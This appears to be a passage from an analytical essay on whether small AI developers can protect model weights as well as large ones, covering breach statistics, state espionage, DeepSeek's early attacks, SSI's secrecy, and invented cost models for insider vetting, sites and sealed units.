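Applying these percentages to stolen weights would be a mistake, because they mostly cover direct costs such as investigations, lawsuits and business lost while systems are down. Verizon's figures exclude uninsured losses and damage to reputation, and they wouldn't normally include the sales a developer loses because a rival is running its model. For a small laboratory with one very good model, those lost sales could amount to most of the company's value.

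### Do larger firms have better security?

On nearly every measure reported by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, larger businesses are better prepared.

| Employees | Board member responsible for cyber security | Formal plan for responding to incidents | Reviews risks from immediate suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 29% | 21% | 12% |
| 10–49 | 37% | not given | 22% |
| 50–249 | 52% | 57% | 30% |
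| 250 or more | 68% | 76% | 48% |

Every large business that answered the question said its senior managers treated cyber security as a high priority, while 30% of the smallest businesses said it was a low priority. In 2025, 84% of large businesses ran staff training or awareness activities, compared with 19% of all businesses. But about a third of large businesses have no board member responsible for security, and more than half don't review their suppliers.

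A small AI laboratory is unlikely to resemble a typical firm of its size, which might be a restaurant or a builder. In the information and communication sector, 51% of businesses have a board member responsible for security, about the same share as among businesses with 50 to 249 employees across all sectors. The laboratory's staff would also know far more about computers than most firms' staff.

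Preparedness may not improve steadily with size, either. *Cyberattacks and Firm Size* (2025), a study by the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, used scores from the risk-modelling company CyberCube and found that preparedness among financial firms follows a U shape, with medium-sized firms scoring worst. If AI developers follow the same pattern, the most dangerous stage may be the middle one, when a company has outgrown its simple early systems but has not yet built the security of a large firm. Anthropic and OpenAI grew through that stage very quickly.

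The evidence on suppliers is mixed. Cyentia found that attacks through trusted outside firms disproportionately affect larger organisations, as one would expect if they have more suppliers. But 55% of the small-firm breaches Verizon recorded involved a third party, compared with 48% of all breaches. Small firms have fewer suppliers but may rely more heavily on each one.

### What the figures leave out

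The best-prepared firms in the UK survey also report the most breaches. Larger firms may have more to defend or attract more attackers, but they are probably also better at noticing breaches. The UK researchers warn that their figures exclude attacks that businesses failed to identify.

A fairly modest difference in detection could explain all of the gap between the breach rates per firm of the smallest businesses (0.54) and the largest (1.17). If the smallest noticed just under half as large a share of their breaches as the largest did, the true rates would be equal. Correcting for this would also raise the smallest firms' already higher rate per employee. Poor detection at small firms therefore weakens the evidence that large organisations suffer more breaches, but strengthens the evidence that they suffer fewer per employee.

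Public records have further biases. Large companies are more likely to be subject to disclosure rules, face lawsuits and attract press coverage. Cyentia suspects that its data sometimes record a subsidiary's incident under the parent company, which would make large groups look worse. In Verizon's data, 99% of incidents at small organisations were confirmed breaches, compared with 88% at large ones, which may be because less serious incidents at small organisations are seldom recorded.

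News coverage is even more selective. Cyentia compared its 2024 records with incidents that the intelligence company Feedly had found, largely through the media. The median loss was $950,000 in Cyentia's records and $28.5 million in Feedly's. Much of what outsiders know about security at AI developers comes from the news or from the companies' own announcements, which probably helps explain why most of the known incidents are at OpenAI and Anthropic.

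The type of attack may matter more than the size of the organisation. Among UK businesses that suffered a cyber crime, 93% had experienced phishing, and only 3% of all businesses had suffered a cyber crime of another kind. Verizon found that ransomware gangs often search widely and attack whichever organisations have unpatched software or passwords that have been stolen. But someone who wants a particular model's weights has to attack a company that holds them, even if other companies are easier to attack.

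Verizon's data, the best-known collection of breaches, can't show whether spies prefer large organisations. Espionage was a motive in 13% of all the breaches but in 0% of those at small organisations, after rounding. However, only 466 breaches were at organisations known to be large, so most of the espionage cases were probably at organisations of unknown size.

### No confirmed thefts of weights

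The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. A year later, there still appear to be no publicly confirmed cases at either large or small developers.

With so few developers, having seen no publicly known thefts is compatible with a high risk. If each developer has a yearly chance q of a theft that becomes public, the chance of seeing none in N developer-years is (1 − q)^N. If there have been five large frontier developers for four years each, that makes 20 developer-years. Even if each had a 5% chance of a theft every year, and every theft became public, there would be a 36% chance of seeing none.

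The next table shows the highest yearly risk of theft that would leave at least a 5% chance of no thefts on record. The row for small developers assumes three closed laboratories, each observed for two years.

| Developers | Developer-years | If every theft becomes public | If one theft in four becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 20 | 14% | 56% |
| Small | 6 | 39% | 100% |

If only a quarter of thefts became public, thieves could have stolen from all three small laboratories every year and there would still be an 18% chance that none of the thefts had become public. The true share may be even lower, because many of the experts RAND interviewed thought the vast majority of top state operations stayed secret.

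The lack of known thefts at large AI developers counts slightly against the idea that they are at much greater risk than small ones. Suppose someone thinks the yearly risk of theft is 1% at small developers and equally likely to be 1% or 5% at large ones. After 20 developer-years without a known theft at large developers, the probability they give to the 5% figure should fall from 50% to 30% if every theft becomes public, but only to 45% if one in four does.

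More years of observation would help only slowly. Even if every theft became public, ruling out a 5% yearly risk of theft per developer with 95% confidence would take 59 developer-years without a theft. Five developers would need nearly 12 years to reach that total.

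## Are small developers safer because states overlook them?

Breach statistics can't show whether spies prefer large AI developers, but there is a plausible reason they would. A state has to know that a developer has something valuable before it will spend much on stealing it, and OpenAI and Anthropic can hardly avoid being noticed. The head of Strider, a firm that sells intelligence on such threats, says in Constantin's article that states target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. A small developer might escape notice, but it will probably have weaker defences if somebody does attack. It is therefore safer only if being overlooked lowers its risk by more than its weaker defences raise it.

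### Attempts and successes

Let t be the chance that a capable state makes a serious attempt on a developer's weights in a given year, and s the chance that the attempt succeeds. The yearly risk of theft is t × s. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Developer | Chance of an attempt (t) | Chance that it succeeds (s) | Yearly risk (t × s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 80% | 5% | 4% |
| Small, overlooked | 5% | 40% | 2% |
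| Small, noticed | 40% | 40% | 16% |

An attack on the small developer is eight times as likely to succeed as one on the large developer. The small developer still has half the large one's risk while states overlook it, but it has four times the large one's risk once they notice it, even if its defences stay the same. The two have the same risk when the small developer's t is 10%, an eighth of the large one's.

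If states overlook the small developer for three years, it has a 5.9% chance of losing its weights in that time, compared with 11.5% for the large developer. If states then notice it in the fourth year, its total risk rises to 21%, while the large developer's rises to only 15%. That fourth year is also likely to be when the small developer has finished a model worth stealing.

Obscurity protects a small developer only from attackers who choose their victims. Ransomware gangs often don't, so they will find a sixty-person laboratory as easily as any other organization.

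### What secrecy can hide

Safe Superintelligence (SSI), Ilya Sutskever's company, has tried harder than most to keep its work out of sight. *This Scientist Left OpenAI Last Year*, a blog post by lennxa, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that SSI discouraged its roughly 20 employees from mentioning the company on LinkedIn. Interview candidates had to leave their phones in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals. The company's website held little more than a 223-word mission statement. According to Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, SSI had no logo and no sign at its Tel Aviv office, though many staff worked from home.

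These habits make some attacks harder. A recruiter looking for an engineer with debts or a grudge needs a list of engineers, which LinkedIn provides for most AI companies. A firm that hires a few people a year, mostly through acquaintances, also gives fake applicants fewer chances to get in.

Rivals also can't distill a developer's model into their own if the developer has no product. The September joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) names six Chinese firms that extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through the developers' own interfaces, cloud providers and resellers. None of those routes gives access to a model that only its developer can use. But a state that wants such a model has no easy substitute for stealing it.

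A young developer also has less to steal. Until it finishes a large training run, it has only small experiments and half-trained models, which are of little use to a thief. This protects it less if its main asset is an idea. According to the Journal, Sutskever told associates that he had found a "different mountain to climb" from the methods he used at OpenAI. If he is right, a description of his method, short enough to email, might be worth stealing years before any weights are.

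### Why a frontier team is hard to miss

SSI could hide its methods and most of its employees' names, but it never hid its existence. Sutskever was famous before he founded it. Investors valued it at $5 billion in September 2024, the year it started, and at about $30 billion by the following summer, according to Technology Magazine's *Top 10* (2025).

In July 2026, SSI announced on X that Nvidia was making a "substantial" investment that would let SSI increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months, and that its research had become worth scaling (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). The announcement gave foreign intelligence services a clear signal of when to start spying on the company.

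A small developer's partners also learn about its work. *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026), a Chinese business article, reports that Nvidia invested $5 billion in SSI and gained "rare access" to its confidential research as part of the deal. Some people at Nvidia and at Google, whose chips SSI was already using, may therefore know things that SSI's own staff would never mention online. Both companies are much more prominent targets than SSI.

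By August 2026 SSI had more than 50 employees and had raised $7 billion, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). One of its investors, Gavin Baker, had just revealed that SSI intended to launch its first model within days. A company has less control over what its investors disclose than over what its staff disclose.

### Do spies bother with start-ups?

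Western intelligence services say that states target technology start-ups. In October 2024 the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, launched Secure Innovation, shared security guidance for these companies (ODNI, *Five Eyes Launch Shared Security Advice Campaign for Tech Startups*, 2024). Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's MI5, said that states like China were "working hard" to steal the intellectual property of innovative start-ups (Quinn, *Five Eyes Launches Security Guidance for Tech Startups*).

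The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Scenarios and Mitigations* (2024) warns that certain states target emerging technology companies "of all sizes, particularly those with weak security". If so, the likelihood of an attempt and its chance of success are connected, because weak security raises both.

The evidence published alongside these warnings is weaker. Most of the named cases involve established firms, such as a French aerospace company that was developing an engine with General Electric. Several of the scenarios that seem closest to start-ups are composites that the British agencies built from realistic situations. NPSA and NCSC's *Secure Innovation* (2023), the British edition, describes two alleged Russian intelligence officers whom the Netherlands expelled in 2020. They had reportedly built a network of people with experience in Dutch science and technology,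 but the account doesn't show whether any of those people worked for small companies. Agencies that give security advice also have some reason to stress the danger. But small firms are less likely to notice a theft, so the shortage of cases is weak evidence that spies leave them alone.

A state that acts through an investor doesn't need to break in, because start-up founders seeking money expect to explain what they have. In one of the British cases, Smiths (Harlow), an engineering company, accepted a takeover by a Chinese investor and signed agreements to share technology and training in return for part of the price. Two years later the investor still hadn't completed the purchase. By then Smiths had lost its licence to make military equipment for western powers because of its links with the investor, and it faced insolvency.

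Spies also target people who have no model weights. Stan (2026) reports in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* that a China-aligned group posed as an Anthropic employee and a former White House official to steal the logins of AI policy experts. If policy experts are worth this effort, a small laboratory with a promising model probably is too.

Many small companies would be easy targets. According to figures cited in the UK government's *New backing for small businesses to protect their intellectual property*, 55% of companies don't screen new staff and 39% have only one protective measure in place. An AI laboratory should do much better, but the government was worried enough in 2025 to subsidise security reviews for up to 500 small and medium-sized firms, including AI companies. Each firm pays £500 and the government pays £2,500, which would cover sensible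 advice but little protection against a determined state.

### DeepSeek's sudden fame

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was little known to the public until it released its R1 model on January 20, 2025. The security company NSFocus detected attacks on DeepSeek's chat service the same day, according to TechTarget's *NSFocus DeepSeek AI hit with well planned DDoS attacks* (2025). A week later DeepSeek said it was facing "large-scale malicious attacks" and limited new registrations. When it moved its service to a new internet address on January 28, the attackers quickly targeted that address too.

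*DeepSeek Locked Down Public Database Access That Exposed Chat History* (Crouse, 2025) reports that researchers from Wiz, a cloud-security firm, also began examining DeepSeek soon after it became famous. Fortune (2025) reported that "within minutes" they found a database of chat histories that anyone on the internet could open without a password. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz got in touch. If the database had been open for long, DeepSeek's obscurity had protected it more than any measure the company had taken.

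None of this amounts to a state trying to steal model weights. The attacks NSFocus described flooded DeepSeek's service with traffic to make it unusable, which doesn't involve stealing anything. XLab, a Chinese security laboratory, did see many attempts to guess passwords, according to *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The report dated the first attacks to January 3 or 4, about a week after DeepSeek released an earlier model, V3.

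NSFocus traced 20% of the attacking infrastructure to the United States, but attackers often use machines in other countries, so this is poor evidence of who they were. Nobody needed to steal R1's weights, because DeepSeek had published them. Still, both hostile and friendly outsiders started probing the company within days of its success.

### A thief who can choose

So far t has been fixed, but a thief chooses targets partly by their value and how easy they are to rob. Suppose a large developer's best model is worth $1 billion to a state and an attempt to steal it has a 5% chance of success, so the attempt is worth $50 million on average. A small developer's model is worth $800 million, but an attempt to steal it has a 40% chance of success, so that attempt is worth $320 million on average. If the two operations cost about the same, the state should try the small developer first. It should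 prefer the large one only if the small developer's model is worth less than $125 million to it.

A small developer can get by with weak security if its model is mediocre, but not if it has a frontier model. Once it catches up with the leaders, it becomes the natural target for states. The large developers might then become a little safer, because a state that already has a nearly equivalent model gains less from stealing theirs.

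This reasoning assumes that the thief knows how good the small developer's model is and how poorly it is protected. A closed laboratory can hide its model's quality fairly well, but weak security is harder to hide because an attacker can test defences without knowing what they protect.

### Cheaper attacks and longer lists of targets

States overlook small targets partly because skilled hackers are scarce, though they may be less scarce than one would think. In *The AI Security Landscape*, a talk from early 2025, Lahav and Nevo said people from the intelligence community had told them that China directly employs more than 100,000 attackers.

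Suppose that 1,000 state attackers work on AI companies and that a serious operation takes 50 people for a year. They can attack 20 targets a year, so a laboratory that ranks sixtieth on their list is safe. If AI tools let ten people do the work of 50, the same 1,000 people can attack 100 targets a year, including that laboratory, even if it has done nothing to draw attention to itself.

Events in 2026 suggest that costs are falling in this way. A criminal used a team of autonomous AI agents to compromise thousands of credentials in less than six hours, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between discovering a software flaw and confirming that an attack on it works has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. In the test of Anthropic's suppliers' software,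 Cathedral's agents reached Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours.

Attackers who work this fast can break in first and decide afterwards whether the victim was worth the effort. Obscurity protects small developers only if attackers have to choose a target before putting any effort into it. AI can also help attackers choose, by searching papers, job advertisements and company records for small teams that a human analyst would never have had time to read about.

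Attackers will probably remain selective for longer about operations that take a lot of resources. Recruiting an insider still takes an intelligence officer who can win someone's trust, and tampering with a shipment of chips takes physical access. The operation that the *SL5 Standard* describes, with about 1,000 experts, would occupy the whole imaginary workforce with one developer. A small developer may therefore still avoid the most elaborate operations even when everybody faces low-effort hacking. It can also use AI to look for its own flaws, though somebody then has to find time to fix them.

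### How long can a successful team stay hidden?

A team with a famous founder may attract attention from the start. An unknown team can go unnoticed until it releases something impressive, but DeepSeek's experience suggests that attacks could begin on the day of the release.

A team that released nothing would go unnoticed for longer, but at the frontier it would still need a computing site big enough to show up in satellite images. The team's name might stay secret for a while, though its host, chip supplier and investors would know it. If the team spends several months on experiments and another hundred days on the main training run, a watchful state has most of a year to find out who is using the site before the weights are finished.

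A team that discovered a far more efficient method could stay hidden longest, because a 5-megawatt site attracts little attention. It would still have to stop investors and former employees from talking, and it would presumably want to use the model eventually, which could expose it. A quiet team might stay hidden for two or three years and a well-known one for a few months, but these are guesses.

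Being overlooked helps a small developer if it uses the time to improve its security. NPSA and NCSC advise founders to start on the first day, because early measures work better and cost less as a company grows. The small developer in the first example would have to cut an attack's chance of success from 40% to 10% to match the large developer's risk once states had noticed it, and it might not know when that happened.

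## Can a small team reach the same security for less?

A small, closed team can probably reach a given security level for less money in total than a large developer, because it has fewer people to vet and fewer sites to guard. But it would spend a larger share of its budget on security, since some costs are the same at any size.

### Adding up the costs

Suppose the yearly cost of holding a given security level is

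C = F + vn + gm.

F is the fixed cost, n is the number of people with access to the weights, and v is the cost of vetting and monitoring each of them. m is the number of sites that hold the weights, and g is the cost of guarding each site. The figures in the table are invented, with F set at $100 million, v at $50,000 and g at $20 million.

| | Small team | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| People with access | 30 | 2,000 |
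| Sites | 1 | 8 |
| Fixed part | $100 million | $100 million |
| Cost of people | $1.5 million | $100 million |
| Cost of sites | $20 million | $160 million |
| Total | $121.5 million | $360 million |
| Everything the firm spends in a year | $1 billion | $20 billion |
| Security's share | 12% | 1.8% |

The small team pays about a third as much for security as the large developer, but that is nearly seven times as large a share of its budget. Security can therefore cost more for large developers and still be a greater burden on small ones.

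Whether security is a barrier to entry depends on the share of each firm's spending it takes. At these prices, the large developer would need 112 sites for security to take as large a share of its spending as it does of the small team's. The result changes if output is measured by the number of frontier models trained. If each firm trains one a year, security costs $121.5 million per model for the small team and $360 million for the large developer, which is a diseconomy of scale.

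The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* shows some of what the money buys at the highest level. The fixed costs include an insider-threat programme and years of work with chip makers on security features. Staff with the most access need interviews, reference checks, intensive monitoring and restrictions that continue after they leave. Each site needs shielded rooms, normally without windows, and entrances with two sets of interlocking doors. Guards must be able to respond to an alarm within five or 15 minutes, depending on how the site stores its secrets.

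A security bill of $121.5 million a year is about 12% of the cost of the chips for one of the largest training runs of 2026, and less than 2% of what SSI has raised. That is a real burden, but it wouldn't keep out a newcomer that could afford frontier training. A team with $100 million a year couldn't afford either the security or the chips.

Small teams may not choose to spend this much, though. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish recalled that Anthropic's whole security team in 2022 was him and one colleague, both part-time. By the time of the talk, the team had a few dozen people and expected to double soon. Anthropic had 85 employees at the start of 2023, so it was about as small as the laboratories that are said to be easy to secure.

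### How large is the fixed part?

The fixed part rises steeply with the security level, and so does the burden on a small team. The next table changes only F in the example.

| Fixed part | Small team's share | Large developer's share |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 4% | 1.4% |
| $100 million | 12% | 1.8% |
| $1 billion | 102% | 6.3% |

In the last row, security costs more than the small team's entire budget, and having few staff hardly helps. The small team could not meet a security requirement at that level, while the large developer would find it expensive but manageable.

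SL5 may well be in this range. Nevo expects full-scale SL5 facilities to need tens of billions of dollars, and wants the US government to own them. Ladish guessed that reaching SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, though he warned that the estimate wasn't well calibrated. If it took a third of the budget at every size, the small team would pay $333 million and the large developer $6.7 billion, and there would be no economies of scale. But he was probably thinking of the leading companies, not claiming that the share is the same at every size.

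Governments could reduce the fixed part of each developer's security costs. Nevo proposes public money for security tools, pilot facilities and quarterly mock attacks by US intelligence and military hackers. Brundage wants governments and philanthropists to pay for openly published designs that let staff use and fine-tune a model without being able to copy it. He thinks such public security resources would be especially valuable to developers with less money. If this help cut F from $100 million to $20 million, the small team would save 8% of its budget and the large developer 0.4%.

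A newcomer may also avoid some of the cost of fixing old systems. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues that building security into a data centre from the start is simpler and more cost-effective than adding it later, and sometimes necessary. But a small team usually rents its data centre, so it benefits only if the owner planned for this level of security before the team arrived.

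### What defence contractors pay

The US Defense Department has estimated similar costs for its contractors. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) has three levels, and RAND's recommendations for SL3 include the measures in the highest level. The estimates below come from the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 3 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025) and from Jivoo, a company that helps contractors comply.

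| Cost of Level 3 | Small contractor | Larger contractor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up | $2.7 million | $21.1 million | 7.8 |
| Each year afterwards | $490,000 | $4.1 million | 8.4 |
| Assessment every three years | $7,174 | $36,308 | 5.1 |

Whether these figures show an economy of scale depends on how many employees each contractor has. If the small contractor has 100 employees and the larger one has 5,000, setup costs $27,000 per employee at the small contractor and about $4,200 at the larger one. If the larger contractor has only 500 employees, its setup cost is about $42,000 per employee, which is higher than the small contractor's.

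The same figures give a rough check on the fixed share of the cost. Over five years, including setup, Level 3 costs a small contractor about $5.2 million and a larger one about $42 million. If the rest of the cost grows in proportion to size and the larger contractor is 50 times as big, about 85% of the small contractor's cost is fixed, close to the 82% in the invented example. If the larger contractor is only ten times as big, the fixed share is about 20%. The comparison between a sixty-person laboratory and a company of 5,000 is closer to the first case. But CMMC covers sensitive information on contractors' ordinary networks, and protecting a cluster of 375,000 chips may have quite different costs.

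### The cost of working slowly

Brundage argues that security is expensive mostly because it slows a company down, rather than because of spending on staff and equipment. The model above leaves out this slowdown.

Suppose strict controls make research 10% less productive, and the small team spends its whole $1 billion on research while the large developer spends $6 billion of its $20 billion. The small team would lose $100 million worth of work and the large developer $600 million. Adding these losses to the security bills raises the total cost to 22% of the small team's spending and about 5% of the large developer's.

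A small team might lose less than 10%, since thirty people in one building can get an approval by walking across the room. Even if it lost nothing, security would take 12% of its spending, more than twice the large developer's total burden of about 5%.

### When a large pool costs more per person

So far the model has charged $50,000 for each person with access, however many there are. This may be too kind to large developers. To keep the total insider risk below a yearly limit r, a developer with n people needs to bring each person's risk p down to about r/n. Suppose that vetting and monitoring one person to that standard costs

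v = k × p^(−a),

where k sets the general level of prices and a measures how quickly the cost rises as p falls. If a is 0.5, cutting someone's risk to a quarter doubles the cost of vetting them. If a is 1, it quadruples the cost. Putting p = r/n into the formula gives a cost of k(n/r)^a per person, so vetting everybody costs

n × k(n/r)^a = k × r^(−a) × n^(1+a).

The total cost therefore grows faster than the number of people whenever a is above zero. The table shows the effect of making the pool a hundred times larger.

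| a | Cost per person | Total vetting cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | 100 times higher |
| 0.25 | 3.2 times higher | 316 times higher |
| 0.5 | 10 times higher | 1,000 times higher |
| 1 | 100 times higher | 10,000 times higher |

In the earlier example, if the small team pays $50,000 for each of its 30 people and a is 0.5, the large developer pays about $408,000 for each of its 2,000. Its total security bill rises from $360 million to almost $1.1 billion, or 5.4% of its spending. That is three times its earlier share but still less than half of the small team's 12%. The large developer's share exceeds the small team's only if a is above about 0.73. At a = 1, the large developer would spend 35% of its budget on security, and security costs would put large developers at a disadvantage instead of new entrants.

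Nobody has measured a. It could be low if software does most of the monitoring, since a stricter setting may then cost little more per person. It could be high because employers do the cheap, obvious checks first, and each later check catches fewer people.

Spending more on vetting may also stop helping at some point. The *SL5 Standard* leaves open whether private vetting can be good enough for SL5 without the government's involvement. Suppose no private employer can get p below 0.01%. A developer with a limit of 2% a year could then give access to at most 200 people, however much it spent on vetting.

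Under two-person control, a theft needs two compromised people, so the yearly risk is about n²p²/2. To keep that risk within 2%, each person's risk, p, can be as high as 0.2/n, ten times the 0.02/n allowed without two-person control. At a = 0.5, vetting each person then costs about a third as much. The total vetting cost still grows as n^(1+a), because p still has to fall in proportion to 1/n.

Confining access works better because it stops n from growing. Suppose the access pool grows as output to the power b. Vetting costs then grow as output to the power b(1 + a), so the cost per unit of output rises only if b(1 + a) is more than 1. With a = 0.5, a developer whose output grew tenfold would pay more for vetting per unit only if its access pool grew more than 4.6-fold.

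If the large developer gave access to only 40 people instead of 2,000, vetting them would cost about $2.3 million at a = 0.5 and $2.7 million even at a = 1. Insiders therefore create a diseconomy of scale only if a is high and the developer can't or won't limit access to a small group.

The number of sites is harder to cut. Eight sites must also each be safer than a single site would be to keep the total risk the same. If a is also 0.5 for sites, guarding eight would cost $453 million instead of $160 million. With 40 people and eight sites, the large developer would pay a total of $555 million, or 2.8% of its spending. So if size does make security disproportionately expensive, I expect the main cause to be the sites where the models run.

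### One project or several?

The closest published debate is about whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note by the research group Forethought, points out that some of the attack surface grows with the number of projects and some with their total size. Merging projects leaves fewer security systems that could fail, but there could be more people and buildings to protect if the merged project is much bigger than the old ones combined.

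A reader objected that a fair comparison should hold total resources fixed. Merging three projects into one would then probably shrink the attack surface, since only one set of software libraries would need checking instead of three. A Forethought researcher replied with a hypothetical in which three labs have 100 employees each. If the US government merged them to beat China and funded the new project heavily, it might have 1,000 staff, compared with 300 across the separate labs.

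The insider formula separates these two effects. If each person has a 0.1% chance of being compromised in a year and everyone has access, the yearly chance of at least one compromised insider is 26% for 300 people and 63% for 1,000. The whole increase comes from the extra 700 people, so merging the labs without hiring anyone would leave the chance at 26%.

Two-person control gives separate labs an advantage that neither side of the exchange considered. A single project with 300 people has a 3.7% chance of having at least two compromised insiders. If those people are split evenly among three labs, the chance that any lab has at least two is 1.4%. Compromised insiders at different labs can't work together to get around the control, because a thief at one lab can't approve a request at another. A merged project could get the same protection by dividing its staff into three groups, each with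 access to different models.

Separate projects are less secure than a single one if one of them is careless and a thief needs only one good model. Ladish favours centralisation partly for this reason. He cites the F-35 fighter project, which involved many companies, and says Chinese hackers broke into some of the less secure ones and used them to reach others. If two labs each have a 2% yearly risk of theft and a third has 10%, the chance that at least one loses its weights is 13.6%. Merging the three would reduce the risk if the merged lab was as careful as the better two.

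Each new developer adds to the overall risk of theft, however well protected it is. If each has a 2% chance of a theft in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year is 9.6% with five developers and 18% with ten. A government that mainly feared the spread of dangerous models might therefore welcome a barrier to entry, even if a small team could be as secure as OpenAI.

Forethought also warns that a merged project might provoke more serious attacks earlier, before it had time to build its defences. The same reader doubted that early theft would matter much, since the models would still be too weak to do great harm. The researcher agreed that the reader might be right but wasn't confident that strong security would be ready before models became dangerous. Forethought concludes that a single project's weights would be harder to steal but adversaries would want them more, so the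 overall effect is unclear.

Governments could instead protect several projects. The Forethought researcher expected that the US government could provide SL4, and perhaps SL5, to two to five of them. That would remove most of the fixed cost for the chosen developers. Newcomers outside the group would still have to pay it, so if only incumbents received public help, it could raise the barrier to entry.

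### How long can a newcomer stay small?

A developer that has to sell its models and hire more people will lose much of its advantage. SSI more than doubled its staff between early 2025 and August 2026. According to Globes, some of its investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. SSI's planned tenfold increase in computing power may also require more sites.

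With the prices from the first example, a successful newcomer's security costs might develop like this. The figures are again invented.

| Stage | People with access | Sites | Security cost | Total spending | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratory | 30 | 1 | $121.5 million | $1 billion | 12% |
| First product | 150 | 3 | $167.5 million | $1.5 billion | 11% |
| Established developer | 500 | 6 | $245 million | $8 billion | 3% |

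As the newcomer grows, its security bill doubles, but security's share of its spending falls by about three quarters. The firm has therefore got past most of the barrier by the time it loses the advantage of being small. The difficult stage is the middle one, when the firm is adding people and sites but its income hasn't caught up. Investors who are willing to pay for a closed laboratory's security might be less patient at this stage, since spending more on security would leave the firm less to spend on attracting customers.

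Some teams might be able to stay small for longer. The *SL5 Standard* predicts that as AI research becomes fully automated, developers will earn more from using their best models internally than from selling access to them. A team of thirty could then do more work by running more AI agents instead of hiring people, though it would have to control what those agents could access. It would also need somebody to pay for the computing power until the research earned money.

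A larger company can also buy a small team. Globes reported that SSI had turned down an acquisition offer from Meta. If SSI had accepted, the people with access to its weights would have joined a company with tens of thousands of employees, although Meta could have kept them separate.

### A small sealed unit inside a large firm

A large developer can try to get the advantages of a small team by creating one. It could put 30 people and its newest model at a single closed site, and keep the rest of the company away from both. Ladish similarly says that a partnership with government would probably mean separating training, testing and safety research from the business side.

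At the prices in the first example, the sealed unit would cost the large developer $121.5 million a year, the same as it would cost an independent small team. That is 12% of the small team's budget but 0.6% of the large developer's. The large developer would still have to protect the older models that it sells from its eight sites. If a lower level of security for those models costs a quarter as much as the higher level, or $90 million, the developer's total is $211.5 million. This is about 1.1% of its spending, and $148.5 million less than protecting every model at the higher level.

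The *SL5 Standard* calls for a network with no outside connections, with smaller enclaves inside it that hold the weights and run only approved software. Researchers in an office elsewhere could use the wider network through encrypted links, and AI models could run their experiments on it without entering the enclaves. But every office on that network would need the same kind of hardened rooms as the data centre. If the 30 people worked in San Francisco and the chips were in Indiana, the firm would have two expensive sites to guard.

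The main drawback is that a firm earns little from customers with a sealed model. RAND considers its sealed data centres too restricted for general use, and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A firm that wants to sell its newest model widely has to take it out of the unit, which puts the weights back at eight sites.

Sealing a model for a few months could still be worthwhile. If a developer keeps each new model in the unit for six months before release, a thief who can only steal released models is always at least six months behind. During those months, the developer can use the new model to help build the next one. If the *SL5 Standard* is right about automated research, the developer may also have less reason to release its best model at all.

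A unit inside a large firm is harder to isolate than an independent laboratory. The unit's staff have friends elsewhere in the company, report to the same executives and may expect to move to other teams. The firm's sales staff will want the newest model early. At SL4, RAND wants the security team to have the power to refuse such requests and the firm to put preventing leaks ahead of its other goals. A chief executive could grant that power and then take it back when a competitor releases something better. The unit also can't expect states to overlook it, since they already know the firm.

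If the unit works, it strengthens the claim that security is a barrier to entry. The large developer can keep its most valuable weights at a single site, with access limited to a few people, and still spread the fixed cost over $20 billion of spending. A newcomer then pays no less in total to protect a frontier model, and that cost takes up a much larger share of its budget.

Newcomers could reduce that burden by sharing a sealed facility. If ten small teams split the $100 million fixed cost equally and each paid for its own people and secure area, each would spend $31.5 million, or about 3% of its budget. A company or government would have to run the facility, and anyone who broke into its shared systems might be able to steal ten models instead of one.
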